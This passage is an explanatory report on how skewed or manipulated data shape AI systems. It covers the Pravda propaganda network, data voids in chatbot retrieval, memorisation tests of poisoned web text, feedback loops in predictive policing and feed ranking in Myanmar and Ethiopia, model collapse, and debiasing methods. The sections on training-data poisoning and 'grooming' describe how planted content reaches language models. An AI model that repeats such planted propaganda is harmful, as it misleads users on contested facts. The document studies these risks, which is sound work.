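In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, all 34 answers with Pravda links came in response to NewsGuard's very specific prompts or the researchers' own prompts on obscure claims. None came in response to the prompts on widely debunked claims. The researchers conclude that the links appeared because of data voids, topics on which reliable sources are scarce, and not because of successful grooming.

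As with the Chinese training data, the network's influence depends on its share of the material on a topic. Suppose each of the 150 sites carries the same false story, and a search engine treats every page on the subject as equally relevant. If 9,850 other pages cover the subject, the network supplies 1.5% of the total, and a chatbot that retrieves five pages at random will probably retrieve none from the network. If only three other pages exist, the network supplies 98%, and at least two of any five pages must come from it. Real search engines also rank pages by how trustworthy they seem, but that helps little when hardly any trustworthy pages exist.

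A made-up event creates a data void because reliable outlets don't report on things that did not happen. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), by an editor at NewsGuard, describes Jepp Hansen, an invented Danish pilot whom Russian media reported killed in a strike on Ukraine. Several chatbots repeated the story. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre in Bucha, which journalists had covered in great detail, every chatbot except DeepSeek correctly blamed Russian forces.

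The data-void explanation does not rule out grooming. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda links for all kinds of prompts, and that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics instead of copying everything. But a network that copies everything will also fill the voids, whether or not its owners planned to. The study is good evidence that people who ask ordinary questions rarely meet Pravda's claims, but weaker evidence that mass publishing doesn't work on topics nobody else has covered. The researchers call their study preliminary and concede that a campaign could target specific voids.

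Later tests suggest that Pravda is a small part of the retrieval problem. In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described an informal check in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims NewsGuard had tested, including the one about Truth Social. Sadeghi reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing the network but repeated its claims from other Russian sources. In October, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reported a test of four chatbots in five European languages by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. Of 300 answers about the war in Ukraine, 18% cited sources tied to the Russian state, but only two links led to Pravda sites. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for slanted ones and 24% for those that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. These figures are not comparable with the repetition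 rates, because a chatbot can cite a source without endorsing it.

The language of the question made little difference in that test, perhaps because all five languages have plenty of independent reporting on the war. NewsGuard found a larger gap between languages for China. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims that favour the Chinese government. Unlike the earlier test, the reported results cover only innocent and leading questions, not malign ones.

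| False claims about | Repeated in English | Repeated in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Western countries | 15% | 25% |
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |
| Both | 24% | 33% |

The subject of the false claims made a bigger difference than the language. Chatbots repeated false claims about Taiwan in English more often than they repeated false claims about the West in Mandarin. Lin and Blachez suggest that few international outlets cover local Taiwanese news, which leaves Chinese state media to fill the gap. But there were only five claims on each subject, so the ones about Taiwan may simply have been harder to check. Three chatbots, including ChatGPT, did worse in English than in Mandarin.

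At least some of these errors came through retrieval. When asked in Mandarin whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot said yes and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency. When asked in English, it found no credible evidence of the petition. But the audit didn't include the same questions with search turned off, so training may have contributed as well.

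### Has Pravda reached the training data?

Most of the Pravda network's articles are too recent to be in the training data of the models that researchers can examine most closely. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, looked for them in the Common Crawl web archive instead. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) reports that the archive held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The network's sites make copying easy by giving crawlers a full list of their pages. Although those 40,000 pages are a tiny share of the archive, they could make up much of its text on an obscure claim.

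To see whether a model had learned such material, the lab gave Llama 3.1 405B the opening of known articles and let it continue. The lab used the version without post-training, whose training data end in December 2023. Most of the Pravda articles appeared later, so the lab could test only older propaganda, and the results varied.

- The model reproduced almost word for word an RT article from January 2023 with a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year.
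- It could not reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.
- It reproduced none of the articles from Glassbridge, a network of sites that spread Chinese state media. The crawler had saved empty pages, because the text loads only when a browser runs a script. But the model did recall a press release from Chinese state television that the network's sites had carried in plain form.

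A model may therefore not learn a text even if it is in Common Crawl. Developers' filters may remove the text, and a page that appears only once affects the model less than one that appears many times. Even a model that can recite an article when given its opening may not assert the article's claims. It may have memorised the RT story along with several articles that refute it, and a chatbot built on that model may well give answers that agree with the refutations.

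DFRLab nevertheless concludes that training data have "already been compromised" and that only full retraining can remove harmful content from a model. A model's recall of a few texts does not establish either claim, and post-training can change a chatbot's answers even when the underlying model retains those texts. The lab also cites a 2025 experiment in which 250 planted documents were enough to corrupt a model, but that model produced gibberish rather than persuasive falsehoods.

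To measure Pravda's effect through training, researchers could adapt the method Waight and colleagues used with Chinese news. They would further train one copy of an open model on web text that includes the network's articles and another copy on the same text without them, then ask both about the network's claims with search turned off. They would also need to vary the amount of reliable text about each claim in the training data, since 40,000 articles may greatly change answers about Jepp Hansen without affecting answers about Bucha.

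## How outputs become the next training data

The Pravda network adds text to the web from outside, but AI systems also change their own training data. Their outputs influence where people go, what they click and what they publish, and later versions learn from the results. This feedback loop can turn a small skew into a large one, even if nobody adds new prejudice.

### Patrols and crime records

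Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 60 crimes in the first and 40 in the second. Software sends each day's patrol to the district with more recorded crimes, and the patrol records one crime there. After 100 days, the first district has 160 recorded crimes, while the second still has 40 because no officer went there to look. The first district's share of recorded crime has risen from 60% to 80%, and after a year it is 91%. Every entry describes a real crime, so a search for errors would find none.

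*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a milder rule, under which the chance of a patrol going to a district equals that district's share of the record. It models the record as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each district. Drawing a ball chooses the district, and if the patrol discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. When crime is equal, the first district's share stays at 60% on average, however long the software runs, instead of moving towards 50%. In any single run, the share drifts at random and settles at a value that depends on the starting counts. For starting counts of 60 and 40, the standard deviation of that value is about five percentage points.

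If the crime rates differ, even this rule produces a runaway loop. Let n_A and n_B be the numbers of recorded crimes, and λ_A and λ_B the chances that a visit finds a crime. The probability that the next recorded crime is in district B is

n_B λ_B / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B).

When λ_B is larger than λ_A, this is always more than B's present share, so B's share tends to keep rising. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10% and 11%, where B should get 52% of the patrols but in the long run gets all of them.

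The long run can be very long, though. If each district starts with 50 recorded crimes, B's average path reaches 60% only when the total has grown from 100 to about 7,200. The loop runs faster if the software discards old records, as the widely used program PredPol does, because new records then count for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with figures from Oakland, California, where police had recorded 609 drug incidents in one area and 379 in another. Estimates of actual drug use implied that the first area should get 56.7% of the patrols, but it was getting nearly all of them within 1,000 simulated days.

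Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the record regardless of where police patrol. Ensign and colleagues stress that these reports don't remove the error completely. But when reported and discovered crimes count equally, the first Oakland area receives about 60% of the patrols under their formula, much closer to 56.7% than to 100%.

That result assumes that people in both areas report crime equally often. In 2022, FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, ran its own simulations and found that large differences in reporting could send most patrols to the district with less crime. People who distrust the police may report less, so their district can also end up with too little protection. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá that predicted fewer crime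 hotspots where victims reported less, whatever the true amount of crime.

FRA also compared ways of choosing where to patrol. Two districts had equal crime but started with 20% and 80% of the patrols. When patrols followed each district's share of recorded crime, the split stayed the same. A simple machine-learning model called naive Bayes sent every patrol to the second district after about 40 weeks. When both districts started with equal patrols, the model still sent all of them to one district, the first in five of ten runs and the second in the other five. The model can therefore create a runaway loop from chance differences, even without a biased starting record, so cleaning up old crime data may delay the problem without solving it.

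### How to break the policing loop

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how often police patrol the district. If officers spend 90% of their days in the first district and 10% in the second, the filter discards 90% of the crimes they discover in the first and 10% of those they discover in the second. When the districts have equal crime, they then contribute equally to the data, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. With this filter, the simulated patrols settled around the correct shares without any change to PredPol itself.

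The remedy requires some visits to every district. In the 60-to-40 example, officers never visit the second district, so reweighting the data cannot show what they would have found there. Sending some patrols at random would supply the missing information. FRA had some success with regularisation, which keeps the model from making extreme predictions. Neither method corrects for officers who treat the same behaviour as a crime in one district and ignore it in another.

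Replacing the software with older methods may not help either. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found feedback loops in traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with high recorded crime. Predictive software was fairer and more accurate on average over that period, but its bias grew faster, so it could do worse in the long run. In some cases, including PredPol trained on all crime records from 2018 and 2019, the loop sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods. In an earlier simulation of drug policing in Oakland, by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, too many went to poor and minority neighbourhoods instead. The direction of the bias appears to depend on the city and on which crimes the data include.

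These are all simulations, in which nobody questions the software's advice. Semsar and colleagues also describe a field trial in which an algorithm chose the patrol areas on some days and human analysts chose them on others. There was no significant racial difference in arrests between the two sets of days, which is some reassurance about the immediate effects of switching to the algorithm. But the trial didn't examine where patrols would go after years of retraining, and the analysts may also have been biased.

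### Ranking by clicks and shares

Social media companies use models to decide which posts appear at the top of each person's feed. A typical model gives a post the score

Σ_k w_k × P(k | user, post),

where k is an action such as clicking, commenting or sharing, P is the predicted probability that the user will do it, and w_k is the weight the company gives it. People can respond only to posts they see, and their responses become training data for the next predictions.

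Suppose 3% of viewers share an inflammatory post and 2% share a calm one. Each starts with 1,000 views. The platform then distributes 2,000 more views each round, in proportion to the shares each post received in the previous round. The inflammatory post gets 60% of the views in the first of these rounds, 69% in the second and 88% in the fifth. By then it gets more than seven times as many views as the calm post, although their share rates differ by only one percentage point.

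Unlike the crime record, the record of shares may be accurate, but engagement is a poor proxy for what people value. A comment condemning a post counts as engagement just as much as one praising it. If the company's detectors also don't detect hate speech in the local language, the ranking spreads the hateful post and nothing removes it.

### Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against Rohingya Muslims in Rakhine State. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A UN fact-finding mission called for senior officers to be investigated for genocide and described the role of social media as "significant". Facebook was so dominant in Myanmar that people there often said it was the internet.

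Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) reports that people linked to the military and to radical Buddhist groups had flooded Facebook with posts that called the Rohingya subhuman invaders and warned of a Muslim takeover. The danger was clear by July 2014, when a viral post falsely blamed two Muslim men for the rape of a Buddhist girl in Mandalay. Deadly riots followed, and the authorities temporarily blocked Facebook. At about that time, the company (now Meta) had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, in Dublin. Activists repeatedly warned the company between 2012 and 2017, and some travelled to its headquarters in California.

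Facebook released stickers for a local peace campaign called Panzagar, or "flower speech", so that users could put them on hateful posts in protest. An activist involved told Amnesty International that Facebook's engagement-ranking algorithm counted the stickers as a sign that people were enjoying the posts, and showed the posts to more people.

Better software alone could not quickly make up for the shortage of moderators. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned, reported local doubts that machine learning could handle Burmese, because there was so little text to train it on. Many people in Myanmar also used Zawgyi, a way of encoding Burmese letters that differs from the international standard, Unicode. The same word can therefore reach a detector as two different sequences of characters, and a detector trained on only one may not recognise the other. Facebook's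 reply, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), confirmed that the lack of a single standard made automatic detection harder.

By November 2018, the company had 99 Burmese-speaking reviewers. Warofka reported that the company had acted on about 64,000 hateful items in Myanmar in the third quarter and had found 63% of them before anyone reported them, up from 13% in late 2017. This is an improvement, but the percentage leaves out hate speech that neither users nor software found. According to an internal document from July 2019, which Amnesty International quotes, the company acted on an estimated 2% of hate speech on Facebook. If that global estimate had also held in Myanmar, the company would have found about 1.3% of the hateful posts there on its own (63% of 2%).

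Facebook admitted that before 2018 it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to "foment division and incite offline violence". In August 2018 it banned 20 people and organisations, including the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing. It also removed pages that posed as independent sources of news and opinion while promoting the military's messages.

The two reports differ on how much responsibility Facebook bears. BSR interviewed about 60 people and focused on how the company enforced its rules. It wrote that the relationship between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood", warned against overestimating Facebook's role, and noted that the platform had greatly expanded freedom of expression. It left open how hate speech spread and recommended research into the question. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called BSR's report "anodyne" and argued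 that it was less of an admission of fault than news coverage had suggested.

Amnesty International had internal company documents that BSR lacked, which the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. In one from 2016, company researchers wrote that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism. In another, from August 2019, an employee cited strong evidence that recommendations and the pursuit of engagement helped hate speech and misinformation flourish. Amnesty International concluded that Meta's algorithms had substantially contributed to the abuses. Asked what it had done before 2017 to prevent this, Meta said it could not comment because of lawsuits, but described its later investments in Myanmar as "significant".

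The documents are good evidence that the company knew its ranking could spread hatred, but weaker evidence of how much anti-Rohingya hatred reached people in Myanmar because of ranking, since the passages Amnesty International quotes concern Facebook as a whole. The military had large audiences and would have spread its propaganda without any algorithm. The company's failure to remove reported posts is better documented. The UN mission repeatedly reported a post that called a human rights defender a traitor and drew comments calling for the person's death. It described the company's response as "slow and ineffective".

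### Ethiopia

War broke out in northern Ethiopia in November 2020, three years after the atrocities in Myanmar, and lasted two years. Amnesty International (2023) concluded that Meta had again failed to curb incitement, this time against Tigrayans, and that its algorithms and business model had contributed to serious abuses. Addis Standard reports that Ethiopian civil society groups and human rights experts had repeatedly warned the company. Amnesty International's *A death sentence for my father* cites Haugen's 2021 statement that Facebook was "literally fanning ethnic violence" in places like Ethiopia.

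That title refers to Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor. Gunmen killed him in November 2021 after Facebook posts attacked him by name. According to Amnesty International UK's *Ethiopia*, Meta's failures contributed to the killing. Meta has denied wrongdoing and says it employs people with local expertise and has improved detection in Ethiopia's most widely spoken languages, including Amharic and Tigrinya.

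As in Myanmar, the case involves failures of both moderation and ranking. The moderation failure is leaving up a post that threatens someone, which better detectors or more staff could correct. The ranking failure is showing the post to people who would not otherwise have seen it. To find out how much ranking increased the post's audience, researchers would need Meta's records of who saw each post and why it appeared in their feed.

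### Experiments on ranking

A US experiment in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose for people with the newest tweets from the accounts they followed. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the political tweets the algorithm chose and 38% of the newest ones, so ranking increased its share by about a fifth.

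A larger experiment by academics and Meta had mixed results. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 20,000 Facebook users for three months around the 2020 election. Some of them, chosen at random, got a newest-first feed. They saw less uncivil content than users who kept the usual feed, but more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. The usual ranking therefore seems to have promoted uncivil content while limiting content from some unreliable sources, although critics later pointed out that Meta had introduced temporary measures against misinformation during the experiment.

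Neither experiment measured the full loop. The researchers changed or compared what individuals saw, while everyone else's clicks still determined which posts became popular and which kinds of post people had an incentive to write. The effect could be larger if feeds changed across a whole country at once, or where, as in Myanmar, organised groups post incitement and few moderators can read it.

### Language models that learn from their own text

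Developers collect training text from the web, and language models now write part of it. A model that learns only from an earlier model's output can lose patterns that were rare in the earlier model's training data. Suppose one document in 1,000 uses a certain dialect, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes 1,000 new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them uses the dialect. The next model would then have no examples to learn from, and the dialect would be missing from the output of every later model trained the same way. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for this progressive loss and the decline in quality that comes with it.

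Common patterns can also become stronger. Developers often set a model's temperature, T, below 1 to make its text more predictable. When the model chooses between two words and the probability of the first is p, the setting changes that probability to

p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)].

Suppose 70% of biographies of engineers use "he". A model that has learned this will write "he" in 72% of its own biographies when sampled at a temperature of 0.9. If each new model learns only from the previous one's text, these small exaggerations compound, and the share reaches 81% after five rounds and 99.9% after 20.

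### The "fairness collapse" study

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) tested whether this kind of training strengthens gender stereotypes. The study used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model by current standards, and 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. After training on these, the model wrote replacement biographies and trained on those, repeating the process for five rounds. It either continued real biographies from their first 30 tokens (the "seeded" runs) or wrote whole biographies after being given three real examples (the "few-shot" runs).

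After each round, the researchers gave the model real biographies that it had not trained on and had it choose between the person's profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. Their gender gap is

√[(1/28) × Σ_c (M_c − W_c)²],

where M_c and W_c are the percentages of men and women in profession c whom the model classified correctly. They also measured perplexity, the number of equally likely next tokens that would be as hard to predict as the text, and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

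| Training | Gender gap | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any synthetic text | 13.2 | 16.1 | 42.1% |
| Seeded, same model throughout | 19.4 | 10.6 | 32.1% |
| Few-shot, same model throughout | 13.5 | 11.3 | 24.6% |
| Seeded, restarted each round | 17.9 | 15.6 | 39.1% |
| Few-shot, restarted each round | 18.9 | 14.3 | 37.3% |
| Human biographies only | 12.6 | 12.0 | 34.6% |

(The last row shows the result of four further rounds on the original biographies, and the four rows above it the results of five rounds on synthetic ones.)

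Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear, a pattern they call "fairness collapse". The first seeded round fits this pattern, as the gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 while the MMLU score hardly changed. But the largest increase, from 15.9 to 20.4, came in the fourth round. By then the MMLU score had already fallen by more than six points, so a developer who tracked general test scores would have had a warning.

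The fall in perplexity is not good evidence that the model was otherwise working well. The researchers measured it on each round's own training text, and a model's text tends to become easier to predict as it becomes more uniform. Perplexity also fell when the model trained repeatedly on the human biographies, probably because it was memorising them.

In the few-shot run that used the same model throughout, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and then fell almost to its starting level. By the end, the model did no better than chance on MMLU, and its accuracy on professions had dropped from 80% to 72%. A model that guesses at random treats men and women alike, so the gap may have shrunk only because the model got worse.

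The human-only run provides the best support for the study's main claim. The model lost nearly as much general knowledge in that run as in the seeded run, yet the gender gap stayed between 11 and 13. Repeated training on a narrow set of biographies therefore explains most of the fall in MMLU score, but not the wider gap. In the main seeded run, the gap widened in 20 of the 28 professions. The model became much better at recognising male attorneys than female ones, and female nurses than male ones. These two professions account for about two-thirds of the increase in the sum of squares from which the gap is calculated.

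The size of the effect is uncertain. The study reports one result per round without a margin of error, and in one of the restarted runs the gap fell from 17.4 to 14.2 and then rose to 18.3. Other measures of bias gave inconsistent results. In the main seeded run, the score on one stereotype test doubled, while on another the model preferred stereotypical sentences slightly less often than before. The experiment shows that synthetic text can widen a gender gap in a small model, but it provides little evidence of how quickly this happens in large models trained on mixed and filtered data.

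An earlier paper, *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024), found similar drift in other kinds of model. When each generation of models learned from its predecessors' outputs, accuracy, fairness and the representation of minorities could all decline, even if the original dataset was unbiased. Choosing representative training batches could counteract some of the harm, so the same loop can also be used to correct a skew.

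### Keeping human data

Mixing human writing into every round limits the drift. In the "he" example, if humans write half of the biographies in each round, the share of "he" settles at about 72% instead of approaching 100%. The human half pulls the average back towards 70% each time.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that model collapse occurred when each generation's text replaced the previous data, but not when developers kept the original data and added to it. In a simple linear model, replacing the data makes the error after n generations n times as large as after the first. If the data accumulate, the error is at most

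1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times as large, which never exceeds 1.65. Real developers are more likely to add new crawls to old ones than to throw the old ones away, so complete collapse is less likely than the replacement experiments suggest.

This result concerns overall error, and a gap between groups can behave differently. Every biography in Proskurina and colleagues' seeded runs kept its real opening, so nearly half of the text in each round was human-written, yet the gap still widened. They did not test a mixture of complete human and synthetic biographies, which would be closer to a real training set. Adding human data also brings back any skew in that data. In the "he" example, it keeps the share of "he" near 70%, even if half of all engineers are women.

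## Methods and laws for correcting the data

To reduce a skew in human data, developers have to change the data, the labels or the way the model learns from them. The table matches four remedies to the faults they address and gives results from studies described earlier.

| Fault | Remedy | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group is missing | Collect more examples from it | In Ceccon and colleagues' census data, the gap between men and women was 21 points with no women in training and 8 points with them | Collection is expensive and can invade the group's privacy |
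| The label measures the wrong thing | Choose another label | Predicting health as well as cost cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores by 84% | Someone has to record the better measure |
| The text contains abuse | Filter it out | A small language model scored 31 for toxicity without 4chan posts in its training text and 46 with them | Filters also remove harmless writing by minorities |
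| The trained model writes abuse | Post-training | Preference optimisation cut the second model's score from 46 to 13 | Covert prejudice, such as prejudice against a dialect, can remain |

### Repeating the text of small languages

If developers can't collect more examples from an underrepresented group, they can give the existing ones more weight or train the model to improve on the group on which it performs worst. Developers of language models usually add weight by repeating text, as Bergmanis and colleagues did for TildeOpen.

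Professional editors then marked the mistakes in texts by three models of similar size. In Latvian, TildeOpen made fewer than one mistake per 100 words, EuroLLM made three and Google's Gemma 2 made almost ten. In Estonian, TildeOpen's error rate was a little over half of EuroLLM's and less than a third of Gemma 2's. The test was small, with two editors per language and 2,000 to 4,000 words from each model.

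Repetition may not fully explain the result. The team also redesigned the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because an ordinary one can need several times as many tokens for the same sentence in a small language. They lacked the resources to train comparison models that left out these changes, since a single training run took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

Repetition also adds no new facts. On questions from national school exams, TildeOpen scored 66.6%, ahead of EuroLLM (62.5%) but behind Gemma 2 (71.2%), which wrote much worse Latvian. Writing better Latvian does not make a model fair to minorities in Latvia, either. The team ran no bias tests, because the standard ones do not cover the Baltic languages, and translated questions about American racial stereotypes would reveal little about Latvian prejudices.

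### Counterfactual examples

A detector can learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of hate, as in the earlier example of a keyword search that returned 59 posts with the word "gay", 40 of them hateful. To weaken the association, a developer can copy each post, replace the group's name in the copy with another group's, and keep the label. Suppose the dataset also has 59 posts with the word "straight", one of them hateful. After swapping in both directions, each word appears in 118 posts, of which 41 (35%) are hateful, so the choice of word no longer helps the detector predict the label.

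A detector can treat two words equally and still be inaccurate. In that example, the true share of posts containing "gay" that were hateful was 5%, so the detector may now flag too many harmless posts containing either word. Adding 741 harmless posts containing "gay" to the training data would restore the true share.

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) tested gender swapping on programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. The programs scored an average of 21.1 points higher on sentences that matched stereotypes about occupations than on sentences that contradicted them. Training the programs on the original text plus a gender-swapped copy, and also correcting their representations of words, removed the gap with little loss of accuracy on ordinary text.

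Swapping one group's name for another in copies of training examples works less well when the meaning depends on the group. A reclaimed slur has no equivalent for most other groups, and a joke that is harmless about a powerful group may be hateful about a persecuted one. Someone then has to check the labels of the copies, so the method saves much less work.

### Annotators from the affected groups

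People who belong to a group can recognise insults that others miss. For *Mod-Guide* (2026), Das, Alam and colleagues recruited 11 Hindus and 11 members of the Chakma, an Indigenous people, in Bangladesh. Over about a month, the participants used private Facebook and WhatsApp groups to share posts that they found insensitive but the majority tended to consider harmless. They supplied 132 examples and explained what was wrong with them.

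The researchers stored the examples and explanations in a searchable collection instead of retraining a model. GPT-4 retrieved relevant passages from the collection before commenting on a post. Mistakes are easier to correct this way because the community can edit an explanation in the collection, but not one trained into a model's weights.

In one post, a user refused to help guard the idols in Hindu temples and offered to come if anyone needed them broken. Participants explained the role of idols in Hindu worship. The system then advised the user to promote respect for different beliefs, but did not mention the offer to break the idols. The explanations seem to have helped the system address the religious beliefs more than the threat.

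Das and colleagues report that retrieval made GPT-4's comments more accurate in context. However, the evaluation questions were about posts from the same collection the system could search, so the results are weak evidence of how it would handle new posts. The collection also contains only insensitive posts, so it cannot be used to measure how often the system would object to harmless ones. Fifteen people rated how useful the comments were, and their ratings varied with ethnicity but not with religion.

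The method is slow and requires people to seek out insults against their own communities. Annotators may also still disagree, as those who judged reclaimed slurs did.

### Training a detector to ignore dialect

Relabelling a large dataset takes time and money. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, therefore tried to reduce bias against African American English while leaving the labels as they were. Their system has three parts:

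- an encoder H, which turns a post x into a list of numbers, H(x)
- a classifier C, which uses these numbers to predict the label y, such as "abusive"
- an adversary D, which uses the same numbers to guess z, whether the post is in African American English

The researchers first train the encoder and classifier in the ordinary way. At this stage, the numbers include anything that helps predict the label, including signs of dialect. Training then alternates between two steps. In one, the adversary learns to recognise the dialect by minimising the average of

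L(D(H(x)), z),

where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. In the other, the adversary stays fixed while the encoder and classifier minimise the average of

α L(C(H(x)), y) + (1 − α) L(D(H(x)), 0.5).

The first term is small when the classifier predicts the right label. The second is smallest when the adversary gives a probability of 50%, meaning it cannot detect whether the post is in the dialect. With the usual logarithmic penalty, L in the second term is 1.20 at a probability of 90% and 0.69 at 50%. The encoder can therefore lower the total by discarding signs of dialect. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, which gives hiding the dialect 19 times the weight of predicting the label.

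They trained detectors on two of the Twitter collections described earlier, one based on Hatebase and the other on a random sample plus Hatebase. The dialect labels came from the statistical model of tweets and census data. They also tested the detectors on 20,000 tweets associated with African American users, which they assumed were all harmless. The table shows the share of harmless tweets in the dialect that the detectors flagged as offensive or abusive.

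| Training tweets | Test tweets | Ordinary training | With the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample plus Hatebase | Same collection | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Random sample plus Hatebase | African American users | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Hatebase | Same collection | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Hatebase | African American users | 23.7% | 24.3% |

The method removed about one in seven false positives for the first collection, with overall accuracy falling only from 81.2% to 80.3%, but it made the problem worse for the second collection.

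Xia and colleagues suggest that the second test was too small. Annotators had labelled 97% of the dialect tweets in that collection toxic and only 49 harmless, so the increase amounts to about two tweets. But false positives also rose slightly on the 20,000 other tweets. The labels are probably part of the reason. If nearly every tweet in a dialect is labelled toxic, the training data contain hardly any harmless examples of the dialect, and hiding the dialect makes the labels harder to predict. The method therefore seems to need at least some correct labels. In the first collection, annotators had labelled 71% of the dialect tweets toxic.

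The encoder hid the dialect only partly, lowering the adversary's accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points. When training continued beyond six to eight rounds, the detector became much worse at recognising abuse. The published results omit false positives for other tweets, so they do not show whether the gap between dialects narrowed.

Later researchers have not found an easy correction. In *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), Garg, Masud and colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that methods for reducing bias had worked less well on toxic speech than hoped. They also described "bias shift", in which a correction moves the bias elsewhere instead of removing it. Developers can adjust newer detectors with a written instruction, without retraining them, but when Chance and Chang did this for reclaimed slurs, their model also became more likely to miss real abuse.

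More capable models can reduce both errors at once, as the larger version of Qwen3Guard did in English, though not in Arabic.

### Documenting a dataset

Researchers could find these faults because they had access to the data. For people without access, developers can publish a record of where the examples came from, who labelled them, what the developers removed and which uses the data do not suit. Such a record does not change a model's answers by itself, so its benefit is hard to measure.

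Bergmanis and colleagues disclosed that they filtered Russian text on topics such as war and LGBT people when preparing TildeOpen's training data, and gave their reasons. Russians who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine can go to prison for up to 15 years, and Russian law also restricts what people may publish about LGBT rights. The researchers argue that Russian web text on these subjects therefore reflects censorship more than public opinion. They admit that the filter may have removed useful material about Russian society. Disclosure lets users of the model weigh that decision, whereas users of most commercial chatbots do not know what the developers removed. Companies have reasons to keep such records private, since disclosure can help competitors and people who want to sue them.

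### The case against collecting more

Philippa Duell-Piening, a scholar of disability and human rights, argues in *The Limits of Representation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that more data about a group can also harm it.

One of her objections is that disability does not fit neatly into categories. The UN disability convention treats disability as the result of an impairment combined with barriers in society. Someone who uses a wheelchair may be unable to work in a building that has only stairs but have no difficulty in one with a lift. Datasets often record only health information, so even a perfectly representative sample of diagnoses could misrepresent disability. Disabled people also differ greatly from one another, and a model may treat a small subgroup as outliers even if its training data include them.

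Another objection is that people with rare combinations of traits are easy to identify. Suppose that in a city of 100,000 people, 10% have a migration background, 4% are gay and 2% have a particular disability. If these traits are independent, about eight people have all three, and a year of birth would usually be enough to single one out. Removing names would not protect them. Models can also reveal personal data from their training sets, and rare records may be at greater risk.

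Duell-Piening's third concern is coercion. Disabled people may have good reasons to keep their condition private, but they have little choice if an essential service with no alternative demands the information. A dataset that respects people's refusals will probably never be fully representative. She also argues that faith in representative data gives organisations no incentive to change their practices.

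More diverse training data does not make a system acceptable if its purpose is harmful. Face recognition that works as well on a persecuted minority as on other people makes that minority easier to track. Since 2 December 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has banned AI systems designed to create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

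The main reply is that people cannot correct a bias they have not measured. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the hospital software because the hospital had recorded patients' race. The EU regulation calls bias detection and correction "a substantial public interest". Duell-Piening's objections apply more strongly to collecting sensitive data for training than to using it in a limited test, because a test needs far fewer people. With 400 volunteers from a group, a tester can estimate an error rate of 10% to within about three percentage points, without adding anyone's record to the training set.

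With 30 volunteers, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so statistics may never reveal much about the smallest groups. Interviews and complaints can still uncover problems a test would miss. Duell-Piening also mentions a proposal to personalise systems instead of classifying disabled people, which would let someone adapt a system without belonging to a well-represented category.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

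The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on the providers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. The European Commission's *Article 10*, a page with the current official text, states that their data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". The standard depends on the system's intended purpose and on the people it is meant for. The data must also reflect the place and setting in which customers will use it, as far as the purpose requires. A provider may combine several datasets to meet the standard. (The Commission's summary on the same page leaves out "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible", which makes the duty sound stricter than it is.)

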